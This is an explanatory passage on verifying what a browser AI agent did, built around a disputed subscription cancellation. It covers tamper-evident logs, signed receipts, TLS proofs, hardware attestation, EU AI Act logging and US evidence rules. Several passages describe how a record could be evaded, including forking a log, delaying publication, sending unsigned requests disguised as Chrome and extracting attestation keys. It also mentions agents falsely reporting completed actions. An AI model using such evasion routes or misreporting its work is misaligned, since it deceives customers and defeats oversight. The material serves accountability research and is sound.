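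A witness that the operator runs proves nothing to a customer, as Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (August 2026) points out. The customer could be the witness herself if the operator e-mailed her the count and hash with its report. That would protect her against the operator, but the streaming site might suspect the two of agreeing on a false log, so it would want a witness that neither of them chose.

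Another individual draft in the IETF's collection gives the witness a larger role. The witness checks that each new version of the log is consistent with the last, countersigns it and publishes the countersignature where the log's keeper can't remove it. This would make it harder for the keeper to show different logs to different people.

Few people seem to use such witnesses yet. Kuan told Help Net Security that halo-record's adopters are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. He plans to fund the project with a hosted witness service, so he has a commercial interest in arguing that operators need one. The argument is still sound, and the protocol lets anyone else run a witness.

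### Publishing the fingerprint

The parties normally have to agree on a witness or a time-stamping authority before a dispute, and the customer and the streaming site had no reason to. Bindschaedler and colleagues get around this by publishing fingerprints on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain and that no single company can rewrite. Their recorder works like this:

1. It chains the events as they occur and groups them into batches, for example of 100.
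2. For each batch, it hashes the events in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash, M, is its root.
3. It combines M with the value for the previous batch: R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}), where H is the hash function and t numbers the batches.
4. It publishes R_t, which is 32 bytes long, with a reference to the previous value.

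To prove that a batch contains the click on "Cancel subscription", the operator discloses that event, the previous batch's value and seven other hashes from the tree. The reader uses these to compute R_t and compares the result with the published value. The other 99 events stay private. If the operator removed a whole batch, the next one would refer to a missing value.

#### What does publishing cost?

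The researchers ran their publishing program 100 times on a test network and measured the computation each publication used. They then estimated the price for 100,000 events, assuming one event per second, fixed network fees and a price of $2,500 for ether, the currency in which users pay the fees. A second-layer network is cheaper, processes transactions in bulk and settles them on Ethereum.

| Events per batch | Time before publication | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a second-layer network |
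|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

An intruder or a dishonest operator can freely rewrite events until the batch containing them is published, so smaller batches are safer. Cost is hardly a reason to choose large batches on the second layer, where one publication would cost about a fifth of a cent, compared with about $6.89 on Ethereum itself.

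Publishing after a fixed number of events may be the wrong approach for a browser agent. Cancelling a subscription might take a dozen actions, so a batch of 100 would stay open until other sessions filled it. An operator could instead close the batch at the end of each session, which the low price of publishing makes practical.

The recorder also adds little work on the operator's computer, roughly 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event on top of the 20 microseconds and 272 bytes that plain logging took. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that the full system adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but their measurements give these as totals that include plain logging. Preparing a publication took about 30 milliseconds, once per batch. Neither delay would be noticeable next to the time it takes to load a web page.

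#### What the tamper tests found

To test detection, the researchers altered a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. In the "fork" test, they made a second version of the log that matched the first up to some point and then differed, and they computed all its hashes correctly.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
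| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed only the edit to the final event, which was one of the ten positions, so the 90% doesn't mean that a hash chain generally misses one edit in ten. The same weakness lets someone delete the last row of an AIVS log unless the verifier recomputes C.

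The Merkle tree's 100% needs a similar qualification, because the attacker in the editing and deletion tests changed an event but left the tree's stored hashes alone. An operator that controls the computer could also rebuild the tree. That is much closer to the fork test, in which the second version went undetected until the researchers compared it with published roots. The bottom row therefore matters most to the customer, because a chain or tree that stays with the operator gives her no protection against a careful operator.

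#### Is a blockchain necessary?

Bindschaedler and colleagues compared blockchain publication with signed fingerprints, time-stamping authorities and public logs run by an organisation, but only in theory. Their experiments included no other outside record, so the results don't show that a blockchain detects more than another reliable outside record would. They accept that a time-stamping authority or a public log may be simpler and cheaper for parties who already agree on one. The advantage of a blockchain is that the streaming site could check the cancellation record without any prior agreement.

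The site would still need to know which published values belong to this operator, so the operator has to announce its account in advance. This also helps with attribution, since a stranger couldn't publish under that account without its key. The blockchain stores only the fingerprints, so if the operator loses the log or refuses to hand it over, the published value shows that a log existed but not what it contained.

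Publication improves integrity, even against the operator, and establishes the latest time each batch could have been created. It does much less for completeness, which Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude from their goals. If an action never reaches the recorder, or the operator drops it before the batch closes, the published value doesn't reveal the omission. They suggest hardware attestation to make the recorder harder to bypass, but haven't built it.

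An operator can also delay publication until it knows how the session ended. If the agent failed to cancel the subscription, the operator could remove the error from the log, rebuild the batch and publish only the altered version. An outsider could suspect this only if she knew when publication was due and noticed it was late.

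## Who outside the operator can vouch for what the agent did?

The website can confirm which requests it received and any change it made to the account. Another party that takes part in the encrypted connection can confirm what the website sent back, and a processor can provide evidence of which program ran on the operator's machine. The customer in the subscription dispute would usually learn most from the website, but the website has a stake in the dispute because it charged her card again.

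### What the website's log can settle

Suppose the streaming site's records for that afternoon looked like this:

| Time | Request received | Reply code | Change to the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Open the account page | 200 | None |
| 14:01 | Open the cancellation page | 200 | None |
| 14:02 | Submit the cancellation | 200 | Renewal switched off |
| 14:09 | Submit a renewal | 200 | Renewal switched on |

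The requests and reply codes would normally come from the web server's log, and the changes from the account history in the site's database. The account history is better evidence, because a reply code of 200 means only that the server handled the request normally, and many sites send that code with a page that shows an error message.

If the agent had stopped before pressing the last button, the server's log would contain the first two requests but no submission at 14:02. Neither a screenshot nor the operator's log can show as directly whether the site received the submission. The server's log is less informative about steps that stay inside the browser. A click that only opens a panel may send no request, so the operator's log could contain five clicks and the server's log two requests, and both could be correct.

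The website's log can't show what the agent saw. Even if the site has a record of what it sent, scripts can rearrange a page after it arrives, and the harness may shorten the text before the model receives it. An investigator who wants to know why the agent treated the task as finished still needs the operator's records.

The site can also edit its log as easily as the operator can edit the action log, and it earns money when a cancellation doesn't register. A cancellation in the site's log is therefore strong evidence for the customer, while a missing one is weaker evidence against her. Her case is strongest if both logs show the cancellation. The operator wants to show a success and the site wants to keep charging, so they have little reason to invent the same event. If the logs disagree, she needs evidence that couldn't have been edited by whoever disputes her claim.

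### A receipt that the website signs

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that a service should sign a statement about each request it gets from an agent. Basu's tool receipts come from the harness, so a dishonest operator could forge them. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service signs with its own key, which the operator never holds. For the cancellation, it would work like this:

1. The customer creates a pair of encryption keys. Her public key goes into an authorization token, a signed digital pass that the agent presents to the site.
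2. The agent sends the cancellation request with the token. The site checks the token's signature, then carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The site writes a receipt with the type of action, a hash of what the agent sent, a hash of what the site returned, the time, and a result of "success", "error" or "denied".
4. The site encrypts the receipt with the customer's public key, signs the encrypted version with its own private key and submits it to a public log that outside witnesses countersign.
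5. The customer later computes the token's hash, searches the log for it, checks the site's signature and decrypts the receipt.

In simplified notation,

receipt = Sign_site(Encrypt_customer(details))

The token's issuer signs the customer's public key as part of the token, so the agent can't substitute another key and divert the receipt. Strangers who read the log can see which site signed each receipt and which receipts belong to the same token, but not the details.

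#### What would the receipt prove?

A valid receipt proves that someone with the site's key signed a statement that a request with this token had this result. If the site charged the customer again, she could show the signed "success" receipt, and the site couldn't plausibly claim that she or the operator had forged it.

She might still not have proof of the cancellation, because "success" could mean that the site accepted a request that needed confirmation by e-mail. Sello lets a site add its own fields, and a useful receipt would include the date the plan ends. The two hashes don't help her by themselves, but if the operator saved exactly what the site returned, she could check that copy against the receipt. A signed hash from the site would make the operator's copy much harder to dispute.

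The receipt could also help show who acted. If only the agent held the token, a receipt for the 14:02 request would link that request to the agent. But a browser agent normally uses the customer's signed-in session and sends no such token. The streaming site would first have to introduce tokens for agents, which is easier for a service that programs call directly than for a website designed for people.

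The order of events might still be uncertain. A compromised site could put a false time in a receipt, so Figuera uses the time the public log added the receipt to decide whether a revoked key was still valid. But sites can submit receipts in the background, so the log's time shows only that the receipt existed by then. That may not be precise enough to show that a cancellation at 14:02 came before a renewal at 14:09.

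#### Missing receipts

According to Figuera, the log can prove that it contains a receipt, but this doesn't prove that the customer has received every receipt that matches her search. If 20 matching receipts exist and the log's operator returns only 10, all 10 still pass every check.

Searching by token may not work yet. Sello's first version uses Rekor, a public log from the Sigstore project, and Figuera warns that Rekor may not support these searches without additional software. A customer could avoid the problem by downloading the whole log, or reduce it by having sites submit receipts to several independent logs and searching them all.

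If an agent never contacts the site, the site issues no receipt. If the customer found no receipt for her cancellation, the agent might not have submitted the request, the site might not have issued a receipt, or the log might not have returned it.

#### Why would a site issue one?

Signed receipts require little computing time or storage. On a laptop, Figuera's program took about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 to check one, and each signed receipt took up 467 bytes. The test used a simulated log on the same machine, so these times exclude sending a receipt over the internet.

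A bigger problem is that sites have no inherent incentive to issue receipts. Figuera acknowledges this, and says nobody had adopted Sello by the time he wrote. If a streaming company signed proof of a cancellation, the proof would mostly help the customer in a dispute. A shop has more reason to sign receipts for purchases, because it could use one against a customer who claims her agent never placed the order. Sites might therefore sign receipts only for transactions where the proof would help them.

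Figuera compares Sello with seven similar projects and finds that none of the others has the receiving service sign. He contradicts this when he writes that in one of them, Signet, the server that an agent calls has signed response receipts with its own key since version 0.4. So Sello's new contribution is probably the combination of this signature with encryption to the customer and a public log.

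### Requests that the agent signs

A site can also ask the agent to identify itself. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a protocol for this, known as Web Bot Auth. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

The protocol is not yet a standard. Meunier and Major last revised their individual draft on 18 August 2026, and a draft from an IETF working group has since replaced it. The group intends its draft to become a standard, but this version expires in March 2027 and its contents can still change.

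The agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address it controls. The agent's software signs parts of each request and attaches the signature, a list of the signed parts, a start and expiry time, and the key's address. The site fetches the key and checks the signature.

A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. This is far better evidence than the "oai" and "claude" labels that investigators found in public scans, which any sender could have chosen. The signature doesn't show that the customer authorised the request, and if an operator uses one key for all its customers' agents, it doesn't show which customer's agent sent it.

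How useful the signature would be in the dispute depends on what the agent signs.

| Parts signed | What the site could show later |
|---|---|
| The site's name, which is enough under the draft | The agent's software signed something for this site within a certain period |
| Also the method and the page's path | It signed a submission to the cancellation page |
| Also a hash of the request's contents | It signed a submission with these particular choices |

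A signature that covers only the site's name is poor evidence of a cancellation. Until it expires, anyone who has seen it, including the site, can attach it to a different request to the same site. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, a limit long enough in this case to include both the cancellation and the renewal. They also encourage agents to sign more of the request, but the draft doesn't require this.

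A site that wants to use a signature as evidence has to save the signature, the signed parts and the public key. Providers replace keys regularly, and the sample key in the draft is valid for 30 days. By the time the streaming site charged the customer again a month later, the key might no longer be at its old address.

#### Unsigned requests

Signing is optional, and most web requests carry no signature. According to Meunier and Major, a site that receives an unsigned request learns nothing about the sender. The customer could have made the unsigned 14:09 renewal in her own browser, or an agent could have made it without signing.

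An agent trying to avoid detection can leave its requests unsigned and use a browser that presents itself as ordinary Chrome. Operators may do this because many sites block or slow down automated visitors. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest clients whose operators want sites to recognise them, so it can help show that a particular operator's agent acted but is little help in proving that no agent did.

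### A proof from the encrypted connection

TLSNotary, an open-source project, can produce evidence without the website's cooperation. So can DECO, a design that researchers at Cornell and elsewhere published in 2020. Both rely on TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website.

A recording of ordinary TLS traffic doesn't prove to an outsider what the site sent. The site proves its name to the browser with a certificate when the connection starts, but the two then share the secret keys that protect the traffic, so the browser could invent a page and protect it with the same keys. Basu's HMAC receipts have the same weakness.

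TLSNotary and DECO deal with this by dividing the browser's keys between two parties. In outline, a proof of the customer's account page would work like this:

1. The operator's software contacts the streaming site together with a second party, the notary. They carry out the browser's side of the set-up jointly, so each has only a share of the keys. To the site, this looks like an ordinary connection.
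2. They encrypt the request for the account page together. They use secure multi-party computation, a method by which two computers calculate a result without revealing their secret inputs to each other.
3. The site returns the encrypted page. The operator's software commits itself to that data before it could have forged a replacement.
4. The operator's software reads the page and discloses the parts that matter, such as "Your plan ends on 3 November". It can hide the rest, including the customer's address. It can also prove a fact about hidden text, such as that the end date falls before the next payment, without revealing the date.

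In TLSNotary, the notary can sign a statement that the operator later shows to others. In DECO's basic design, the second party is whoever wants the proof, which could be the customer.

#### What would this add to a screenshot?

A proof of this kind would rule out the two fakes that image-detection software can't catch. An imitation site would fail because the proof includes the real site's name, and changing the page in the operator's browser would not alter the data the site sent. The proof would also guard against a page that shows a success message before the server has replied, provided the operator's software requests the account page again after the cancellation and proves what the server returns.

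The proof covers only data exchanged over the connection, so it can't establish that the agent clicked anything. It may include the request the software sent, but a script can send the same request without a click. The data also doesn't include the agent's reason for sending the request. Like a screenshot, the proof can't show which person on a shared account cancelled, or rule out a later renewal.

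An operator that can hide parts of the text could make the rest misleading. For example, it could disclose "Your plan ends on 3 November" and hide the next line, "once you confirm by e-mail". The customer should therefore ask for the whole passage about her plan, with perhaps only her name and payment details hidden.

The notary also has to be independent of the operator. If the two cooperate, they have all the keys between them and can fabricate a page.

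#### Cost

The joint computation takes much more time and data than loading a page normally. Research prototypes have typically needed seconds for a short exchange, and proofs about hidden text take longer. Some later systems reduce this overhead by having the second party relay the encrypted traffic and keep a copy. The second party must then be certain that it is connected to the real site and that nobody can tamper with the traffic between them.

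Running an agent's whole browsing session this way, with all its images, scripts and videos, would make little sense. The harness could instead let the agent work in a normal browser and then make a single proof of the account status, which is often only a few lines of text. This would answer the question the customer cares about most, and the streaming site wouldn't have to agree to anything. It wouldn't document the steps the agent took.

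### What can a processor prove?

Evidence about the agent's clicks has to come from the operator's machine. Hardware attestation lets a processor sign a statement about the software running on it, so an outsider doesn't have to take the operator's word for what that software is.

Hardware attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated area where a program can run while the machine's administrator cannot read or change its memory. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement. The program can then request a signed statement containing the measurement and a hash of some output, such as a log. Anyone can check the signature against keys that the chip's manufacturer publishes.

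The IETF's *RFC 9334* (2023) describes a general architecture for such checks, with three main roles.

| Role | What it does | In the subscription dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about its own software | The operator's machine, with the harness running on it |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the values it expects | A service that knows the harness's correct hash |
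| Relying party | Uses the verifier's result to make a decision | The customer or the streaming site |

The customer can't easily do the check herself. *RA-WEBs* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2024) notes that no browser supports it, and cites a survey in which 53.1% of people said they would stop using a service, or consider stopping, if they had to install extra software. The paper instead proposes a verifier with its own website, which shows the result in a pop-up window.

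The verifier in RA-WEBs also watches public lists of website certificates, in case the service's operator redirects visitors to another machine. A new certificate can take up to about 24 hours to appear on these lists, and monitoring services can add to the delay, so a switch could go unnoticed for a day or more. The researchers' experiment used a program that only returned the word "hello". It shows that existing browsers can support the method, but doesn't show whether users would read the pop-up.

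#### A correct hash of a bad recorder

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program works. If an operator ran Anthropic's skeleton harness, which returns "clicked" without contacting a browser, the processor would sign an accurate statement that this harness had run.

Someone therefore has to read the program's code and confirm that it produces the expected hash. Akama and colleagues accept that this works only if the operator hands over the source code. If the operator does, attestation has an advantage over trust in the operator, because one expert can examine the harness and thousands of customers whose sessions ran the same version can rely on the result.

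### TRACE

On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would take over TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). TRACE is a specification for records that use hardware attestation to document how an AI agent ran. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing products, developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, then contributed it to the foundation.

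The sample in PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the page for the project's Python package, contains these fields:

| Field | Contents in the sample |
|---|---|
| Subject | The identity of a payment-processing agent |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a hash of its weights |
| Runtime | An AMD processor feature and the program's measurement |
| Policy | A hash of the rules for the agent, and whether the software enforced them |
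| Data class | "Confidential" |
| Tool transcript | A hash of the transcript and the number of calls, here three |
| Build provenance | Which system built the software |
| Appraisal | The verifier's name and its result, "affirming" |
| Transparency | A link to an entry in a public registry |

The tool transcript matters most for the cancellation, but the record holds only its hash and the number of calls, so the operator would still have to produce the transcript. The customer could then check that nobody had changed it and that it contained three calls.

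The model field is harder to interpret because an operator that uses Claude over the internet doesn't have the model's weights, so its own processor can't measure them. The hash in that field would then be a claim by the operator or the model's provider, even though it appears in a record that a processor helped to sign. For each field, readers need to know whether the hardware measured the value or the software filled it in.

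*TRACE v0.1* does not include the model's reasoning in its sample. A separate Internet-Draft, the IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), applies attestation to records of agents' conversations, partly so that reviewers can detect actions that don't fit the reasoning. But such a record would establish only what the model wrote.

#### Publishing the records

TRACE uses a public registry, an append-only Merkle tree like those in other logging systems, to make later changes to records detectable. Each record links to its registry entry. In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026), a TRACE developer at OPAQUE described the registry as still in progress in late July. Until it works, the operator can withhold an attested record of a failed cancellation.

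The sample record shows why an outside date matters. Its issue time corresponds to 23 June 2025, but the date in its registry link is 23 June 2026. This is presumably a mistake in an example that nobody meant as evidence.

#### Who supports it, and who uses it?

AMD and Intel sell the processors that sign these records, Microsoft rents out machines that contain them, and OPAQUE sells software for them. All four companies benefit if customers come to expect hardware attestation. Their commercial interest doesn't make the specification worse, and the Linux Foundation's involvement should make it harder for one company to control it.

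However, its governance is not entirely clear. The Linux Foundation's announcement originally named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

The announcement also reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the Python package within ten weeks. Automated build systems can download the same package many times a day, so this count is a poor measure of how many agents produce TRACE records. It is an even poorer measure of use by browser agents, which neither the announcement nor the sample record mentions.

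### The browser may be outside the protected area

Siddique also describes cMCP, an open-source program that produces TRACE records. It works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents call tools. The agent sends its tool calls to cMCP, which acts as a gateway:

1. Before handling any calls, cMCP loads a policy and includes its hash in the attestation.
2. For each call, it checks the policy and allows the call, blocks it or removes part of it.
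3. It adds the call and the decision to a log inside the protected area.
4. It produces a signed record for the whole session, or for each call if the operator has chosen that setting.

Suppose the streaming agent controlled its browser through this gateway. The record could establish that the agent asked to click "Cancel subscription" and that the policy allowed it. But the browser would be outside the area that the processor protects, so the operator could have replaced it with a program that returned "clicked" and did nothing.

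Siddique writes that a record currently covers which tools the agent called, the policy decision on each call and which policy was in force. An extension to the tools themselves is planned for later. His description is the right one for a browser agent, but his company's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, has made a much broader claim. Infosecurity Magazine reports Fulkerson's view that widespread use of TRACE would let people limit agents' actions and prove what those actions were.

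An operator could go further and run the browser inside the protected area along with the harness. The attested log would then be good evidence that the software performed the click and received a particular page. The log would be considerably more accurate, because neither the operator nor the agent could easily alter its entries.

Even an accurate recorder on an uncompromised processor can't guarantee that the page was right, because it will save a misleading confirmation page exactly as it arrived, just as a screenshot would. The recorder also documents only the sessions that run on it, so an attested log of a cancellation at 14:02 can't show that the operator didn't run another agent on an ordinary machine at 14:09.

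cMCP also has a software mode that needs no special hardware. This is useful for developers who want to try it, but a record made this way has no processor vouching for it. The customer would need to check that before giving it more weight than any other log the operator had signed.

### Can the operator get around the hardware?

Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in trusted execution environments. Unmitigated Risk's *Confidential Computing’s Inconvenient Truth* (2026), a blog post by a supporter of the technology, argues that the list of vulnerabilities grows every year and that the systems for checking attestations don't work at scale. Some vulnerabilities let other software on the machine infer protected information from side effects such as timing. Manufacturers can often fix or reduce them with updates, so a verifier should check the version of the processor's internal software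 as well as the program's hash.

Physical access is more worrying in this dispute. Siddique cites TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems with a device that cost less than $1,000. The device sits between the memory and the rest of the computer. Someone with such a key can sign a false statement that an approved harness ran.

AMD and Intel both say these features are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable for a company that rents a cloud server and wants to protect its data from other people's software. It is less adequate for the customer, because she wants to check the operator's honesty, and an operator that owns its servers has physical access to them.

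An operator that rents machines from a large cloud provider can't easily attach a device to them. But it could buy its own machine, extract a key from it and use that key to sign false records. A verifier could make this harder by accepting records only from machines that the cloud provider confirms are in its data centres. The customer would then have to trust the provider as well as the chip's manufacturer, but neither has much reason to lie about one streaming subscription.

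## What do regulators, standards and courts ask of such records?

The law requires much less than the safeguards described so far. The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs, but not to hash them, sign them or give a fingerprint to an outside witness. In the United States, a court can admit a screenshot based on a witness's explanation of where it came from, and the jury then decides how much to believe it.

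### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Three articles of the Act deal with logs, and all three apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
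| 26 | Deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

High-risk uses include systems for employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. An agent that ranks applicants on a recruitment site would probably be high-risk, while one that cancels streaming subscriptions normally would not. A customer who runs an agent for private purposes is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

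The law, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, describes the logs mainly by their purpose. They must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes in the system, and events that the provider and deployer need to monitor it. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The company with the recruitment agent would have to decide for itself whether to save a screenshot of each applicant's profile, the DOM or only the final ranking.

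Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require companies to prove that their logs are unaltered, but some vendors say it does. Containment AI's *EU AI Act Art. 12* (2026), for example, tells companies that the article "requires you to prove they weren't altered". Stone, who also has a log format to promote, writes more accurately that the Act requires logs but specifies no format. Protecting logs may still be sensible, because a regulator might find an unprotected log unconvincing.

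*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission discussion site by a member of the public, argues that even a complete and unaltered Article 12 log can prove nothing in a dispute, because it is the operator's own record of its own behaviour. That goes too far if the log shows the agent failing. The post also describes a hypothetical dispute that begins eighteen months after the event. By then the operator could have lawfully deleted the log, since the minimum retention period is six months, and that would be a bigger problem for the customer than a missing signature.

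Others think the usual logs would not satisfy Article 12 in any case. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many serious failures come from confusion over how responsibility was divided between people and the system, and that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't capture this. If a recruiter approved a ranking without knowing that the agent had skipped half the applicants, the action log could look normal. This is a good argument for logging what the recruiter saw and approved. It is less clear whether Article 12 already requires this, because its wording on what logs must contain is so general.

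None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Containment AI's page, dated April, still gives the August 2026 deadline.

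The legislators cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A standard on logging was still a draft in November 2025, when ISO/IEC (2025), the international standards bodies, submitted *AI system logging* for comment. The draft covers which events to log and how to balance security, privacy and performance. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, outlines a logging standard for Article 12 in which routine operation, automated checks and human interventions trigger logging. Human interventions could include a user's approval of a payment. If the final standard required tamper-evident logs, many providers would probably adopt them, because a provider that follows a standard officially recognised by the EU is presumed to have met the corresponding duty.

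### Do voluntary standards go further?

Companies can also seek certification under voluntary standards. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and its control A.6.2.8 deals with event logs. The organisation must decide at which stages of a system's life to keep logs, and must keep them at least while the system is in use. Stone notes that the control defines no data structure. ISMS.online's *AI system recording of event logs* advises companies to have provably tamper-evident logs with reliable timestamps and named actors, but this advice comes from a compliance vendor, not from the standard itself.

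AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, is more specific. An April 2026 copy of the relevant control, in myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, makes logging mandatory and treats retention periods and access controls as core measures. It lists protection against tampering as "supplemental", among the things a company "may include". That doesn't support Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record and told Help Net Security in August 2026 that AIUC-1 was among the standards that "now require tamper-evident runtime logging".

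The standard changed soon afterwards, so Kuan may have been right by August. In May, AERF (2026), which proposes a format for signed receipts, compared that format with the AIUC-1 controls. By then log integrity had moved from item E015.3 to E015.4, and a new item for agents covered tool inputs and results, authorisation events and, where available, the model's reasoning. AERF's summary describes tamper-evident logs but doesn't specify whether they are mandatory. A company that needs to know would do better to check how the current edition labels that item than to rely on a developer who hopes to sell witness services.

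The April copy also lists typical evidence for each control, much of it screenshots. A company can show an assessor a screenshot of its logging code, retention settings or write-once storage. The screenshot shows how the system was configured at one moment, but not whether the harness used those settings on the day an agent cancelled a subscription, or whether the log from that day still exists.

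Infosecurity Magazine suggests a harder exercise, in which the company picks one consequential action that an agent took in the past week and tries to establish, from existing records alone, who the agent was, what it could do, why the software allowed the action, what influenced it and in what order events happened. An assessor could ask for this along with the screenshots. The exercise would immediately reveal a missing log, but not a carefully falsified one.

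HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, requires a log of the exact input to the model, the time, the user account, the request's origin, the exact output and the model's version. For a browser agent, the logged input would include every screenshot and all page text that the harness sends to the model. HITRUST leaves protection of the log to the organisation's own policy.

### What can the customer get a copy of?

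An operator can meet all these standards without giving its customers any records. The records customers can get depend on the product, and makers have often changed their rules.

When OpenAI launched Operator, an early browser agent, in January 2025, it said it might keep chats and screenshots for up to 90 days after a customer deleted them. If the streaming customer had deleted her chat on the day of the cancellation, she would no longer have had the screenshots when the next charge appeared a month later, but OpenAI might have. Operator took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, for instance to type a password. That was a reasonable protection, but it left the record without pictures of the steps the user performed.

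Businesses often expect more, such as an audit log that an administrator can export, but some products may not provide it. When Anthropic brought Cowork, a desktop agent that can also work in a browser, to business customers in early 2026, it warned them that Cowork's activity did not appear in their audit logs, compliance interface or data exports. A company that had switched on audit logging for its chat accounts could easily have assumed that the logs covered Cowork too.

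A customer in the EU can also request the records under data protection law, which entitles her to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about her, normally within a month. She could send requests to both the operator and the streaming site and compare their records. Both have some grounds for withholding material, and either may have already deleted its logs.

### Getting a record admitted in the United States

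A dispute over one streaming subscription would probably go to arbitration or small-claims court, where the evidence rules are looser. In a larger case in federal court, the customer or the operator would have to satisfy the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states have copied.

The party offering a record first has to authenticate it. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims it is. The judge doesn't have to believe that it is genuine. For the confirmation screenshot, the evidence might take one of these forms:

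- The customer testifies that this is the image the agent sent her. She can't testify that the website displayed that page, because she wasn't watching.
- The image contains details that would be hard to explain otherwise, such as her e-mail address, her plan and a confirmation number.
- Under Rule 901(b)(9), an engineer describes how the harness captures pages and shows that the process produces accurate results.

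*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, discusses a criticism that this last route confuses authenticity with reliability. A browser agent's screenshot, for example, can be the genuine output of a harness but unreliable because the harness captured the page one second too early. The essay also reports a warning in the rules committee's October 2025 memo that abolishing the provision could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

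#### Certification by hash

Since December 2017, a party has been able to replace the live witness with a written certificate from a qualified person.

| Rule | What the person certifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 902(13) | An electronic process that gives accurate results produced the record | The operator's engineer explains how the harness writes its log |
| 902(14) | A copy of electronic data matches the original | A technician compares the hashes of the log and the copy |

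For the log of the cancellation, certification under Rule 902(14) would work like this:

1. A technician computes the hash of the log file on the operator's server.
2. She copies the file and computes the hash of the copy.
3. If the hashes match, she signs a certificate that explains what she did.
4. The operator gives the customer notice and makes the copy and the certificate available, so that the customer has a fair chance to challenge them.

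The matching hashes show that the copy is identical to the file when the technician copied it. If the operator changed "pending" to "cancelled" on Tuesday and the technician copied the file on Thursday, the hashes would still match.

A certificate under Rule 902(13) can establish that a record is authentic, but not who took the action it shows. The committee's note to the rule gives the example of a printed webpage containing a defamatory statement. Even if the page is certified as authentic, the defendant can still argue that he didn't post the statement. Similarly, even if the server log of the 14:09 renewal were authentic, the streaming customer could still argue that someone else had renewed the subscription.

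#### Admission and weight

Because the threshold is so low, a court could admit two records that contradict each other. The operator's log might include a click on "Cancel subscription" while the streaming site's log contained no such request. An engineer from each company could certify its own log, and the jury would then have to decide which to believe. A witness's fingerprint, a trusted timestamp or a signed receipt from the site would matter most at that point, even though admission didn't require one.

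Hearsay rules may not cover a model's report of its own actions. These rules restrict the use of out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true. The federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so an automatic timestamp generally isn't hearsay. "I have cancelled your subscription" reads like a person's assertion, but no person made it. If a court treated that sentence like a timestamp, it would avoid a hearsay objection that the same words from a human assistant might face, even though it is the least reliable line in the transcript.

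### A fabricated image that a court caught

In *Rossbach v. Montefiore Medical Center*, a nurse sued a New York hospital for sexual harassment and retaliation. Her main evidence was an image of three suggestive text messages that she said her supervisor had sent. She testified that she could not take a screenshot on her iPhone 5 because its screen was cracked, so she photographed it with an iPhone X.

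The hospital first received the image as a PDF. After questioning the plaintiff under oath, the hospital asked for the original file and hired a forensic expert to examine it. The Second Circuit's *Rossbach et al. v. Montefiore Medical Center et al* (2023) describes what the expert and the trial court found.

| What they examined | Problem |
|---|---|
| Her account of how she made the image | It showed no cracks, discoloured patches or flicker, and no sign of the finger that she later said she had held on the screen |
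| The file's metadata | It lacked the data that an iPhone X attaches to a photograph, and further analysis indicated that the image was not a photograph at all |
| The messages' appearance | The icons, contact details, font and emoji did not match an iPhone 5, or any iPhone |
| The phones | The passcode she supplied for the iPhone 5 didn't work, and she had disposed of the iPhone X during the lawsuit |

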